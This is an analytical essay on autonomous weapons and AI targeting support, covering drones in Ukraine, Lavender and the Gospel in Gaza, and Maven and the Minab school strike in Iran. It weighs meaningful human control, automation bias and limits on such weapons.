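A limit on the **number of engagements** doesn't prevent the first mistake, but it restricts how much damage a mistake can do. It is particularly useful against the clustered errors described above. If the program mistakes every tractor in a valley for a tank, a weapon limited to two strikes will destroy at most two tractors. A loitering munition with one warhead has this limit built in. For a swarm, commanders also need a limit on the whole group, because one strike per drone still allows 1,000 drones to make 1,000 strikes. The limit also works when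 nobody is watching, unlike a stop order, which takes effect only after the stopping delay.

**Surroundings.** The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This limit is the main protection for bystanders, but it is probably the hardest for armies to accept because it rules out most uses in towns. To keep civilians out, forces can declare and enforce an exclusion zone at sea or put up barriers and warnings on land. SIPRI and the ICRC warned that clearing an area does not relieve users of their duty to judge each attack.

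**The program must not be able to change its mission.** All the other limits depend on this one, because they don't constrain a program that can relax them. It might extend its search area, run for longer, or decide that a new kind of object serves its commander's purpose. The fictional army vehicle discussed earlier did something similar when it took an unauthorized detour.

A program that learns during a run raises the same problem even if its settings stay fixed, because it may start matching different objects to the same target profile. Tests would then lose their value as quickly as GIGA said legal reviews do. The ICRC considers such weapons likely to be indiscriminate by nature. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, whose group behavior may surprise their users.

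Under a ban on learning during a run, developers could still use learning to make a weapon safer, for instance by teaching it to recognize a decoy. They can collect the data during one run, retrain the program afterwards and test it before the next. The ban also doesn't need to cover every adjustment the weapon makes. A drone may fly around a storm, provided it doesn't change what it may attack, where, or until when.

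**Automatic shutdown** protects against lost communications, malfunctions and supervisors who don't react. When the weapon leaves its permitted area, reaches its time limit or malfunctions, it stops, returns to a set place or destroys itself. The ICRC would require a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism for any autonomous weapon that people can't supervise and switch off, plus a backup that disables the weapon if that mechanism fails. Shutdown can also be dangerous. A drone that destroys itself over a village may hurt people there, and one that falls to the ground intact leaves live explosives behind.

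A shutdown mechanism doesn't relieve commanders of their other duties. The ICRC argues that the rule of precautions may require them to choose a weapon that lets a human intervene before the strike, if using one is feasible. This argument is important in Ukraine, where engineers on both sides have built drones that continue an attack after losing contact with their pilots.

### Why jamming moves decisions onto the drone

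The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches video from its camera and sends back steering commands, usually by radio. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise on the same frequencies. It often stands close to what it protects, so the noise gets stronger relative to the pilot's signal as the drone approaches. The link therefore tends to fail in the last part of the flight, when the pilot needs it most.

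The simplest remedy for a lost link is to automate only the final approach. The pilot finds a target while the video is still clear and marks it on the screen. The program then keeps the marked object in view and steers toward it, even if the link fails. People in the industry call this "last mile" guidance. Under the ICRC's definition, a drone that only locks on to a target a person has already selected is not an autonomous weapon.

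This remedy fails if the pilot loses contact before finding a target. The drone can then abort the mission, fly to preset coordinates, or select a target by itself. Preset coordinates work for a building, but not for a truck that has driven away. For moving targets, designers who don't want the drone to abort have a strong reason to let the program choose the target.

A drone might do without a radio link because the link can be jammed, drone detectors can pick up its signals, and pilots have become prime targets. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) explains that Ukraine could use jammers and detectors against the standard version of the Molniya, a cheap Russian plywood drone with a declared range of up to 40 kilometers. The title exaggerates, since the article reports that Ukraine had just shot down the version with AI.

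But jamming doesn't always force armies to replace a drone's pilot, because they can replace the radio link instead. A fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone can carry both the video and the commands. Russia is developing drones of this kind alongside autonomous ones. The cable limits where the drone can go, and there still has to be a pilot at the other end.

### What Russia and Ukraine have fielded

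Russia and Ukraine both used last-mile guidance in several drone models before fully autonomous drones appeared, according to the New York Times reporter Andrew Kramer. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), he distinguishes it from full autonomy because a remote pilot still selects the target. In June 2026 the Norwegian journalist Valle reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots were still flying the drones by hand until the final approach. This was usually true, but there were already exceptions.

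CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat, the V2U, and that level of confidence seems about right. Ukrainian technicians who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognize objects but none of the communication parts an operator would need. This doesn't prove the drones were autonomous, because a drone without a radio could also be flying to stored coordinates. Their observed behavior is better evidence. CSIS cites V2Us that selected targets independently and used visual markings to coordinate as a group.

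The best-documented case is the Molniya drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Ukrainian officials and drone experts say Russian operators programmed it to fly to a particular gas station. Near the station, the program itself selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall and exploded. One of the dead was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student who had tried to run away.

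The evidence comes mainly from one side in the war, but it is fairly detailed. The drones in this series of attacks had no antennas, and they carried Jetson Orin minicomputers, which the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs that the Times took of other recovered drones. Several types of Russian weapon contain this computer, so its presence alone wouldn't show that a drone selected its own target. But the Russians hadn't encrypted the computer from the gas station attack, so Ukrainian officials could read which kinds of object its program looked for. They also found stored images of the terrain, which the drone had compared with its camera's view to stay on course.

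Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. CSIS had already reported civilian casualties from the V2U, but those may have been injuries, or deaths that nobody could trace as firmly to a choice made by software.

The evidence for autonomous Shaheds, the larger long-range drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, is weaker. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, carried a report of a Shahed that used machine vision for last-mile guidance on its final approach. In July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defense ministry, predicted in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that it was only a matter of time before Russia fully automated them.

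On the Ukrainian side, an analyst with a drone regiment told 24 Канал, in *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), that drones increasingly finish their missions after Russian jamming cuts off the operator. That could mean nothing more than last-mile guidance. Two other drones seem to go further:

- **Bumblebee.** Swift Beat, a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, makes this drone. Soldiers of the Khartiia brigade described a program that picks out a particular target from a whole database, locks on and guides the drone to it. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026) adds that the drone can work with or without a pilot.
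- **Hornet.** George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington, said that its partial AI guidance lets it "independently select its target" once it is over Russian territory. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that nine of 13 videos of drone strikes showed places more than 80 kilometers behind the front. At that distance it is difficult to maintain a radio link.

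The soldiers and Barros were describing what the drones can do, not identifying a strike in which a program chose the target. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defense minister, has also confirmed that the country tested a fully autonomous system. It is reasonable to believe that both countries have drones that can select their own targets, but it is much less clear how often either relies on this ability.

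Even in the Zaporizhzhia attack, people selected the gas station, loaded the terrain images and decided which objects the program would look for. When a drone is said to have "chosen its own target", the choice may have been narrow or wide. Choosing a tank at a particular gas station is a much narrower choice than choosing a truck anywhere along a highway.

### What the limits would have changed in Zaporizhzhia

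The Molniya already operated within some of the limits described above. It flew to one site, its target profile was apparently narrow, and it could strike only once. If we judged it only by area, duration and number of engagements, it would look fairly well controlled.

The attack breaks the limits on the type of target and the surroundings. Local air defense officials describe the pumps and propane tanks at these gas stations as civilian objects. Even if troops had been refueling there, the station would have been a military objective only because of its use, not by its nature, and it stood in a populated city. The limits on area, duration and number keep a weapon close to what its user intended, so they can't protect civilians from a user who intends to hit a gas station in a city.

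Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that developers had trained the program in virtual reality. A simulation can provide 30,000 trials cheaply, but those trials are evidence of the error rate in Zaporizhzhia only if the simulated streets, including their walls, resemble the real ones. Some of the other drones failed to explode and remained intact, which suggests the hardware was also unreliable.

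A pilot ordered to hit the same tanks would have endangered the same people, and Russian pilots could have carried out such orders. But a pilot might have seen someone running and turned away, or at least avoided the wall. The people who launched the drone gave up that chance by sending one without antennas.

### The dispute over weapons aimed at people

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. Subject to the other limits, it would allow autonomous attacks on tanks and warships, even though these usually have people inside.

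Its main reason is that a person's legal status depends on context and can change within seconds. That status may depend on motive, as in Asaro's example of civilians who join the fighting. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them stays protected, but one who steals them for the enemy may not, and a camera can't tell the two apart. Surrender is also hard to recognize, because there is no single agreed way to do it. Some governments treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle before raising his hands may also produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder it and fire. Wounded soldiers who can no longer fight are protected too, and they may be lying still or moving in ways that a program can't classify.

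The ICRC adds that if an army used such weapons in large numbers, the weapons could repeatedly strike soldiers already out of the fight. This might break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC also warned that police forces might adopt the weapons and that armed groups and criminals could acquire them.

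The ICRC cites landmines as a precedent. Governments first tried to restrict mines, but most decided this was not enough for mines triggered by a person, and banned those in 1997. Mines designed for vehicles face no such ban. The ICRC notes that the most successful bans came before armies had used the weapon, as with blinding lasers. There may not be much time left for such an early ban. Kramer lists "person" alongside "military truck" as categories a targeting program can learn to recognize, so a drone that targets trucks may need only different training to target people.

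The comparison with mines is helpful but incomplete. Much of the harm from landmines comes from their staying active for years, and a 20-minute time limit would remove that danger, but a mine would still explode whether a soldier or a child stepped on it.

Armed forces that want to keep the option of using these weapons can reply that enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and that many stretches of the front have no civilians left to confuse them with. Some experts argue that weapons with AI are safer than the alternatives, because an artillery shell can't detect what it is about to hit, while a drone with a camera might be able to hold off. Armed forces can also argue that an army whose enemy jams its radios and hunts its pilots needs such weapons if that enemy uses them. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose legally binding rules on autonomous weapons in general, according to The Straits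 Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

How reliably a weapon selects lawful targets depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose a program classifies 99% of people correctly, and an army sends drones running it over a town with 1,000 civilians and 10 fighters. The program will mark about 10 civilians and 10 fighters as targets, so about half of the people it selects will be civilians. Over a trench with 10 fighters and no civilians, the same program has no civilians to misidentify. Limits on the area and surroundings in which a weapon operates can therefore solve much of the problem of telling civilians from fighters.

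Limits on where a weapon is used can't solve the problem of surrender, because soldiers also surrender in places without civilians. This is why, according to the 2020 report, a human would probably have to supervise or directly control weapons aimed at people in all circumstances. For some weapons aimed at objects, the report accepted that limits on the weapon and its surroundings might occasionally be enough without supervision.

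The ICRC would allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank but not a person, even though a tank crew may also want to surrender. This is inconsistent if the purpose is to protect soldiers who have stopped fighting. The distinction makes more sense as a judgment about how reliable a target profile can be. A tank remains a military object in nearly all circumstances, but no set of sensor readings can reliably show that a person is someone it is permissible to attack.

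The comparison with artillery is fair when the only alternative is to shell the trench, because a drone that sometimes recognized a surrender would be an improvement. But the alternative is often a drone with a pilot, who can see a soldier drop his rifle and steer away. Where a pilot could control the drone over a fiber-optic cable, the ICRC's argument about precautions applies, and the case for letting a program select people is weak. That case is stronger when the target is beyond the cable's reach.

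The reply to the argument from speed also applies to the argument from necessity. As Schwarz and Dorsey point out, an enemy's conduct doesn't release a government from its own obligations. The military advantage of full autonomy is also disputed. Valle judged that it might be technically possible in Ukraine but was hardly desirable from a military point of view.

To justify autonomous weapons aimed at soldiers, an army would have to show that the program can recognize surrender. By the rule of three, showing that it misses fewer than one surrender in 1,000 would require about 3,000 trials without a miss. The trials would have to include soldiers who are wounded, half hidden by smoke, or surrendering in ways the test's designers had not anticipated.

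## Approving targets that a program proposes

When a decision-support system proposes targets, a person approves each one before anyone attacks it, which formally meets even the every-cycle reading. But approval controls the outcome, and so avoids the main problem with weapons that select their own targets, only if the person would refuse a bad target. Someone who can't tell bad targets from good ones, or has no time to look, can approve every strike without affecting which targets are hit.

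### From data to strike

Suppose a militia once repaired its radios in a building that is now a bakery. Years ago an analyst recorded the building as a workshop, and the record is still in a database. A program combines that database with satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports, then scores every building in the district. The bakery scores just above the threshold somebody chose. An analyst opens the file and confirms the match, an intelligence officer signs off, a commander orders the strike, and a pilot drops the bomb.

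Armies organize these steps differently, but the people involved are likely to see something like this:

| Step | What the person sees | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst records data | One report or image | How a program will use it years later |
| The program makes a list | The names or buildings above the threshold | How many more mistakes a lower threshold would let in |
| An analyst and an officer approve an entry | An image, coordinates and reasons for suspicion | That several of the reasons come from one old record |
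| A commander orders the strike | A summary and an estimate of civilian harm | How carefully the others checked |
| A pilot or missile crew attacks | Coordinates, a time and perhaps live video | Why the building is a target |

The bomb can hit the bakery without anyone being especially careless. The officer trusts the analyst, the commander trusts the officer, and all three rely on conclusions drawn from the same outdated record. A recent photograph of the street would reveal the mistake, but someone would have to ask for it.

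Adding reviewers gives an army little extra control over its targets unless the reviewers look at different evidence. Suppose a target list contains 1,000 mistakes and four people review every entry, each catching half of the mistakes that reach them. If each reviewer uses separate evidence, about 63 mistakes get through. If they all read the same file, whatever fooled the first reviewer will probably fool the others, and the number is closer to 500.

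Whoever sets the threshold may also have more influence than anyone who approves individual targets. If lowering the threshold adds 10,000 entries and three in ten are wrong, that one decision has created 3,000 mistakes. An officer who later opens one of the new files sees nothing unusual about it.

### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

The best-known account of nominal approval comes from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call described Lavender, a program that marks people as suspected militants. Their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The officers had themselves used AI to generate targets, according to the text Progressive Hub reposted.

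Lavender lists people as targets, while the Gospel proposes buildings. According to The Conversation, an earlier +972 report described the Gospel as producing targets "almost automatically". The Conversation also describes Where's Daddy?, a program that alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list comes home. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operation Swords of Iron*, a military journal article, also mentions a program called Fire Factory and argues that these tools together changed every phase of Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop.

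According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the report, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list reportedly had as many as 37,000 names. The data behind the program also included some civil defense workers, who are civilians and do rescue work. A program that learns to identify militants from such data will tend to mark other rescue workers too.

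Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). It didn't require them to examine why the program had marked someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to check the person was male. The sources also said the military knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time.

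### What a 20-second check can catch

An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name can approve 180 an hour, while one who spends 30 minutes on each can approve two. Checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours of work at the faster rate and 18,500 at the slower one. A team of 20 could finish in less than two working days at the faster rate, but would need nearly four months without a day off at the slower one.

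In *The Human-Machine Team*, a book published under a pseudonym, the head of an Israeli intelligence unit complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Anyone who wants more targets will see human review as an obstacle, but it also gives someone a chance to notice a mistake.

If 10% of the list was wrong, it contained 3,700 people who weren't militants. Officers who caught half of these mistakes would have left 1,850 on the list. They probably couldn't have caught close to half by checking whether each person was male, because that check removes only women. If one in ten of the people listed by mistake was a woman, the check would have left 3,330.

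The 10% figure is rough. According to +972, it came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen names. If the sample had 400 names, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13% because of chance alone, or between 2,600 and 4,800 people. The rate also depends on whom the checkers counted as a militant. If they had accepted people with loose connections to Hamas, the list would have looked more accurate than it was. We also can't infer from the rate how many people died because of Lavender's mistakes, since the military didn't necessarily attack everyone on the list.

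Spending longer on each name would help only if the officers used the time to look at new information. An officer who reads the program's summary for 30 minutes instead of 20 seconds might find an inconsistency, but might also just become more familiar with a wrong conclusion.

Even if a suspect has been correctly identified, the military may kill his family too if it strikes because an alert has shown that he is at home. An officer who has confirmed only that the suspect is a man has not considered the family, so somebody else has to make the proportionality judgment before the strike.

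### The Israeli military's denial

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). In a longer statement (2024, last updated October 2026), the IDF called it "completely false" that either Lavender or the Gospel selects targets autonomously.

The statement describes several stages of human review. The Gospel suggests buildings or other objects for an analyst to look into. The analyst must independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander, who is never the person who identified the target, then decides whether to strike. Staff must assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike separately. Analysts may not identify a target from a Gospel suggestion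 alone, or treat someone as a militant just because he is in Lavender.

If officers followed these procedures, approval in Gaza was far from nominal. But the military mostly described its rules, while +972's sources described what officers did in the first stages of the war. Both could be largely accurate if officers rushed through checks that the rules required. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether the army authorized officers to adopt Lavender's lists without further research.

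Neither side has produced evidence that settles this. The sources in the +972 report are anonymous, and Fortune couldn't verify their claims. RUSI, a British defense think tank, thought it more likely that software combined the intelligence while people created the actual targets, partly because commanders would want several people to cross-check each target. However, Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. These flaws are a problem even if every analyst takes their time, because reading bad data carefully doesn't make it more accurate.

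Both sides agree only that the two programs exist, that they direct analysts' attention toward particular people and buildings, and that a person approves each target. The military could clear up much of the remaining disagreement by publishing how long analysts spent on the programs' suggestions and how many they rejected, neither of which is in its statement.

If the reports of hurried checks are right, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests they may have come from a mix of fatigue, pressure to produce large numbers of targets, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. These causes need different remedies. Training might reduce automation bias, but it won't help an analyst who has too many names to check in the time available.

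### Maven in the Iran war

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a large air and missile campaign against Iran. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, thanks partly to AI, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). *STATEMENT FROM ADM. BRAD COOPER BEFORE THE HOUSE COMMITTEE ON ARMED SERVICES* (2026) put the total at over 13,500 strikes in 38 days.

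The main program was the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and to help choose the weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). In March, Cooper, who leads US forces in the Middle East, described the use of AI without naming any system. He said AI could cut work that used to take hours or days to seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (DefenseScoop). In April he told reporters that "humans are always in the loop" (IANS, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*).

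There is no good reason to doubt that a person formally approved the strikes, but we can't tell what that person knew from Cooper's assurance or the number of targets. Reviewing 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each takes 500 hours, which 63 people could do in one eight-hour shift. The whole campaign averaged about 355 strikes a day, which would have required about 22 people. Some targets need far more than half an hour, and analysts had prepared many of them years earlier. Still, the US military has enough staff to review targets at this pace if it wants to, so reviewers don't have to settle for a 20-second check just because a program proposes targets quickly.

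In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the software largely did what its designers intended, but that the people using it may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thought leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If commanders judge a targeting staff by how many targets it produces, they have little reason to add reviewers.

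Reports also differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which is in dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article syndicated in the Oman Observer, says Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The reports may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a target when an officer approves it. How much Claude contributed depends on what the officer did before approving it. The Israeli military similarly distinguishes between suggesting targets and selecting them.

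### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Iranian officials said it killed at least 156 people, including 120 children and 26 teachers, and some counts are higher. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack (Yeung, 2026, *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*). The US government dismissed the report as not credible.

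In March, an official told NPR that American investigators had also reached a preliminary view that the United States was at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). By July, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor released the investigation's findings (AP, 2026). The findings were still unpublished in late October, so most of what we know about the decision itself comes from unnamed sources.

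The military probably hit the school because of outdated intelligence, which is the explanation sources gave CNN. They said it was attacking a neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Anyone looking at recent images could have seen that the site had changed. Satellite pictures show that builders added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to Washington Post reporting in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017.

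At least one US government analyst had identified the site as a school, but the analyst's note sat in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database, The Decoder reported, citing the LA Times. In a July letter, Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked why the military had ignored the analyst's concerns and why the school stayed on the target list for years after the warning. CNN's sources said commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated target intelligence for the sake of "expediency", KEYT reported. If that is right, the approvers lacked information but also had a reason to look again, and they went ahead without doing so.

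Maven's role is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that drew on people involved in the military's internal review. They said that records still labeled the school a Revolutionary Guards facility, that Maven included the school in its recommended sites for the first day, and that some staff at US Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Maven had also cut the work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg didn't report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not an official finding.

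In March, officials had told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common kind of human mistake. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Bloomberg account. People may have failed to update the site's record, and Maven may then have ranked the site as it should rank a naval facility. The software would have worked correctly but still helped speed up a strike based on an outdated record.

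A former senior defense official, whom AlterNet's *'Total embarrassment'* quotes from The Guardian, described years of analysis and "layers of oversight", but said that a site may go unreviewed after it enters the database until a strike is under consideration. That makes the last review before the strike especially important. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, which left more to check at that stage.

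Bloomberg's sources said that specialists in preventing civilian harm, who might have caught the mistake, never assessed the site. They would have asked who was in the building, a different question from whether it matched a military record. Bloomberg linked the missed assessment to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. NPR had reported in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically scaled back the office that Congress created to prevent civilian harm.

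The tracking condition discussed earlier requires that a school at the target would change the outcome. There was a school at the target in Minab, and the strike went ahead anyway. Public images and an analyst's note showed signs of the school, but neither reached anyone who acted on it. This is strong evidence that the targeting process as a whole lacked meaningful control over that strike, regardless of what the final approver was thinking or how large a part Maven turns out to have played.

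A program could also have helped. Some targeting experts told the LA Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This seems like a good use of AI because it adds evidence from outside the old record. It would be much less useful if commanders could ignore the flags when they were in a hurry.

### How accurate the proposals are

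Supporters of targeting software argue that it can protect civilians by making strikes more precise. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, tried to test this by examining the US military's early use of the targeting software Maven in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased, and it found no evidence that the software had reduced it. But the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could explain an increase by itself. The analysis gives reason to doubt that Maven has already been shown to save lives, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused any deaths.

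According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. At the overall rates, an analyst who always deferred to Maven would have made about 24 more mistakes in every 100 identifications than one who ignored it.

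The software has probably improved a lot since then, and recognizing a vehicle in an image is only one part of choosing a target. A better program also would not have solved the problem in Minab, where the building was at exactly the recorded location. But the figures show why deference matters. When a person is more accurate than the program, or knows something it doesn't, their approval adds something only if they are willing to disagree with it.

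### Experiments on deferring to a machine

Holbrook and colleagues tested that willingness in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They gave students and online volunteers a simulated drone mission. Each participant saw a rapid series of aerial pictures with symbols that marked enemies and civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it showed enemies or civilians and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion, and the participant could change the answer.

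To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike, and urged them to treat the simulation as real. Yet when the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers only about 50%, no better than chance. They also became more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

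The memory test was difficult and participants couldn't look at the marked picture again, so it wasn't foolish to defer to a robot that might have a better memory. The result therefore applies more to a rushed officer with no other evidence than to an analyst who has an hour and can order new images.

In one way, the experiment was easier than real targeting. Participants had to commit to an answer before they heard the robot's, so they had a judgment of their own to defend. An officer who opens a file already labeled "militant" may never form an independent judgment. This also weakens the Israeli military's stated aim of a "full match" between the Gospel's recommendation and a human identification. A match is good evidence if the analyst reached the same conclusion without seeing the recommendation, but not if the analyst started from it.

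Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a much larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI, and they could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in themselves also affected the results.

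It would be wrong to apply either experiment's error rates to military staff. Targeting officers have training, access to other intelligence, and careers that may suffer if they approve a strike on a school. They also work long hours under orders, sometimes with friends in danger, which could make them defer to the program more than a volunteer would. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short course on AI could make officers defer even more, if it teaches them just enough to trust the program.

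Studies of other professionals show that experience alone doesn't prevent people from relying too much on automation. When Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots in a flight simulator in the 1990s, the pilots also made mistakes by relying on automated cues. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments. This gives some reason to think that naming the person who answers for each approval would improve the checking as well as help a court afterwards. The reported overconfidence in Maven at Central Command fits the same pattern, but the claim comes from unnamed sources and doesn't show how common the problem was.

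### Signs that approval is nominal

Very short checks are the easiest sign of inadequate review to measure. An investigator can compare the time between opening a file and approving it with the time needed to examine even one piece of outside evidence. The median is more informative than the average, because a few long reviews can raise the average even when hundreds are short. A short final approval may still be fine if other people have spent weeks on the target and the approver knows what they did. A commander can reasonably approve a missile factory as a target in two minutes if analysts have been watching it all month and someone has looked at it that morning.

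An officer's refusal rate can also help show whether they are catching mistakes. If 10% of the proposals are wrong, an officer who reviews 50 of them should refuse about five. The chance that a random set of 50 contains no mistakes is about 0.5%, so an officer who never refuses is almost certainly missing some. But a low refusal rate could also mean that the list contains few mistakes. Trainers can find out which by planting mistakes in a practice list. If they put 20 known civilian sites into a list of 1,000 and the officers approve ten of them, the officers are probably missing about half of the real mistakes as well. They may miss more, since real mistakes can be harder to spot than planted ones.

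Independent evidence is harder to count but often the most important thing to ask about. An investigator could remove from the file the program's recommendation and everything derived from the same records, then see what reason for the strike is left. If nothing is left, the approver has only confirmed that the program produced a recommendation. The date of the newest independent evidence also matters. In Minab, that evidence would have had to be less than about ten years old to show the separate entrances.

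A quota for approved targets can make approval a formality by leaving reviewers too little time for each one. Four reviewers working eight hours each have a combined 32 hours. If their commander wants 100 approved targets a day, they can spend about 19 minutes on each, assuming they refuse none. If the commander wants 1,000, they have less than two minutes. Each refusal leaves less time for the other targets, because the reviewers have to find a replacement. To avoid this, a commander has to set the time for each review first and accept that some proposed targets will go unapproved when the reviewers fall behind.

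## Supervising a running system and stopping it

Supervising a weapon that fires by itself differs from approving targets. A supervisor on the loop has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to know to stop the weapon, and get the order to it before it does much more damage.

Even an alert supervisor can't notice some faults. In February 1991 a Patriot, an American air and missile defense system, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 US soldiers. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that the Patriot's software lost precision the longer it ran. Congressional auditors later found that the battery had been running for about 100 hours and that its clock was off by about a third of a second, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometer. Technical specialists knew about the error and had written a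 fix, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A rule to restart the computer every few hours would have helped more than a better supervisor.

### Why automation makes the job harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), argued that automating an industrial process may add to the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator to deal with whatever they couldn't foresee. The operator then has the hardest work and less practice for it, because the machine now does the routine tasks that kept their skills fresh. Engineers may also install a machine because it performs better than people, then ask a person to check its performance. Bainbridge concluded that the more advanced a control system is,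 the more crucial the operator may be.

Experiments on attention show that people quickly get worse at watching for rare events. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth, who was studying radar operators for the Royal Air Force, had people watch a clock hand for two hours and press a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Alternating half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest largely prevented the decline.

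People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even over short periods. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A good weapon makes mistakes much less often than that, so its supervisor may miss an even larger share of them.

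An imperfect supervisor can still be worth having. The weapon in the earlier example, with one wrong engagement in 10,000 cycles, had a 25% chance of at least one wrong engagement in eight hours. A supervisor who prevented 70% of wrong engagements would lower that chance to about 8%. But this assumes the supervisor can act before the weapon fires, and people who have been watching a machine need time to take over.

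Most of the evidence on taking over from an automated system comes from driving. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control of an automated car when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading. A 2019 review of 129 studies, many of which involved more urgent situations, found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds.

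Weapon crews have more emergency training than ordinary drivers, but their task is harder in two ways. A weapon's supervisor may have to find the fault without an alert like the one that prompted drivers in the simulator to take over. After taking over, the supervisor still has to work out whether a symbol on a screen is a missile or a friendly aircraft, while a driver can see the road. The slowest driver's takeover time matters more than the average here, because a commander can't choose who will be on watch when something goes wrong.

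### The Tornado

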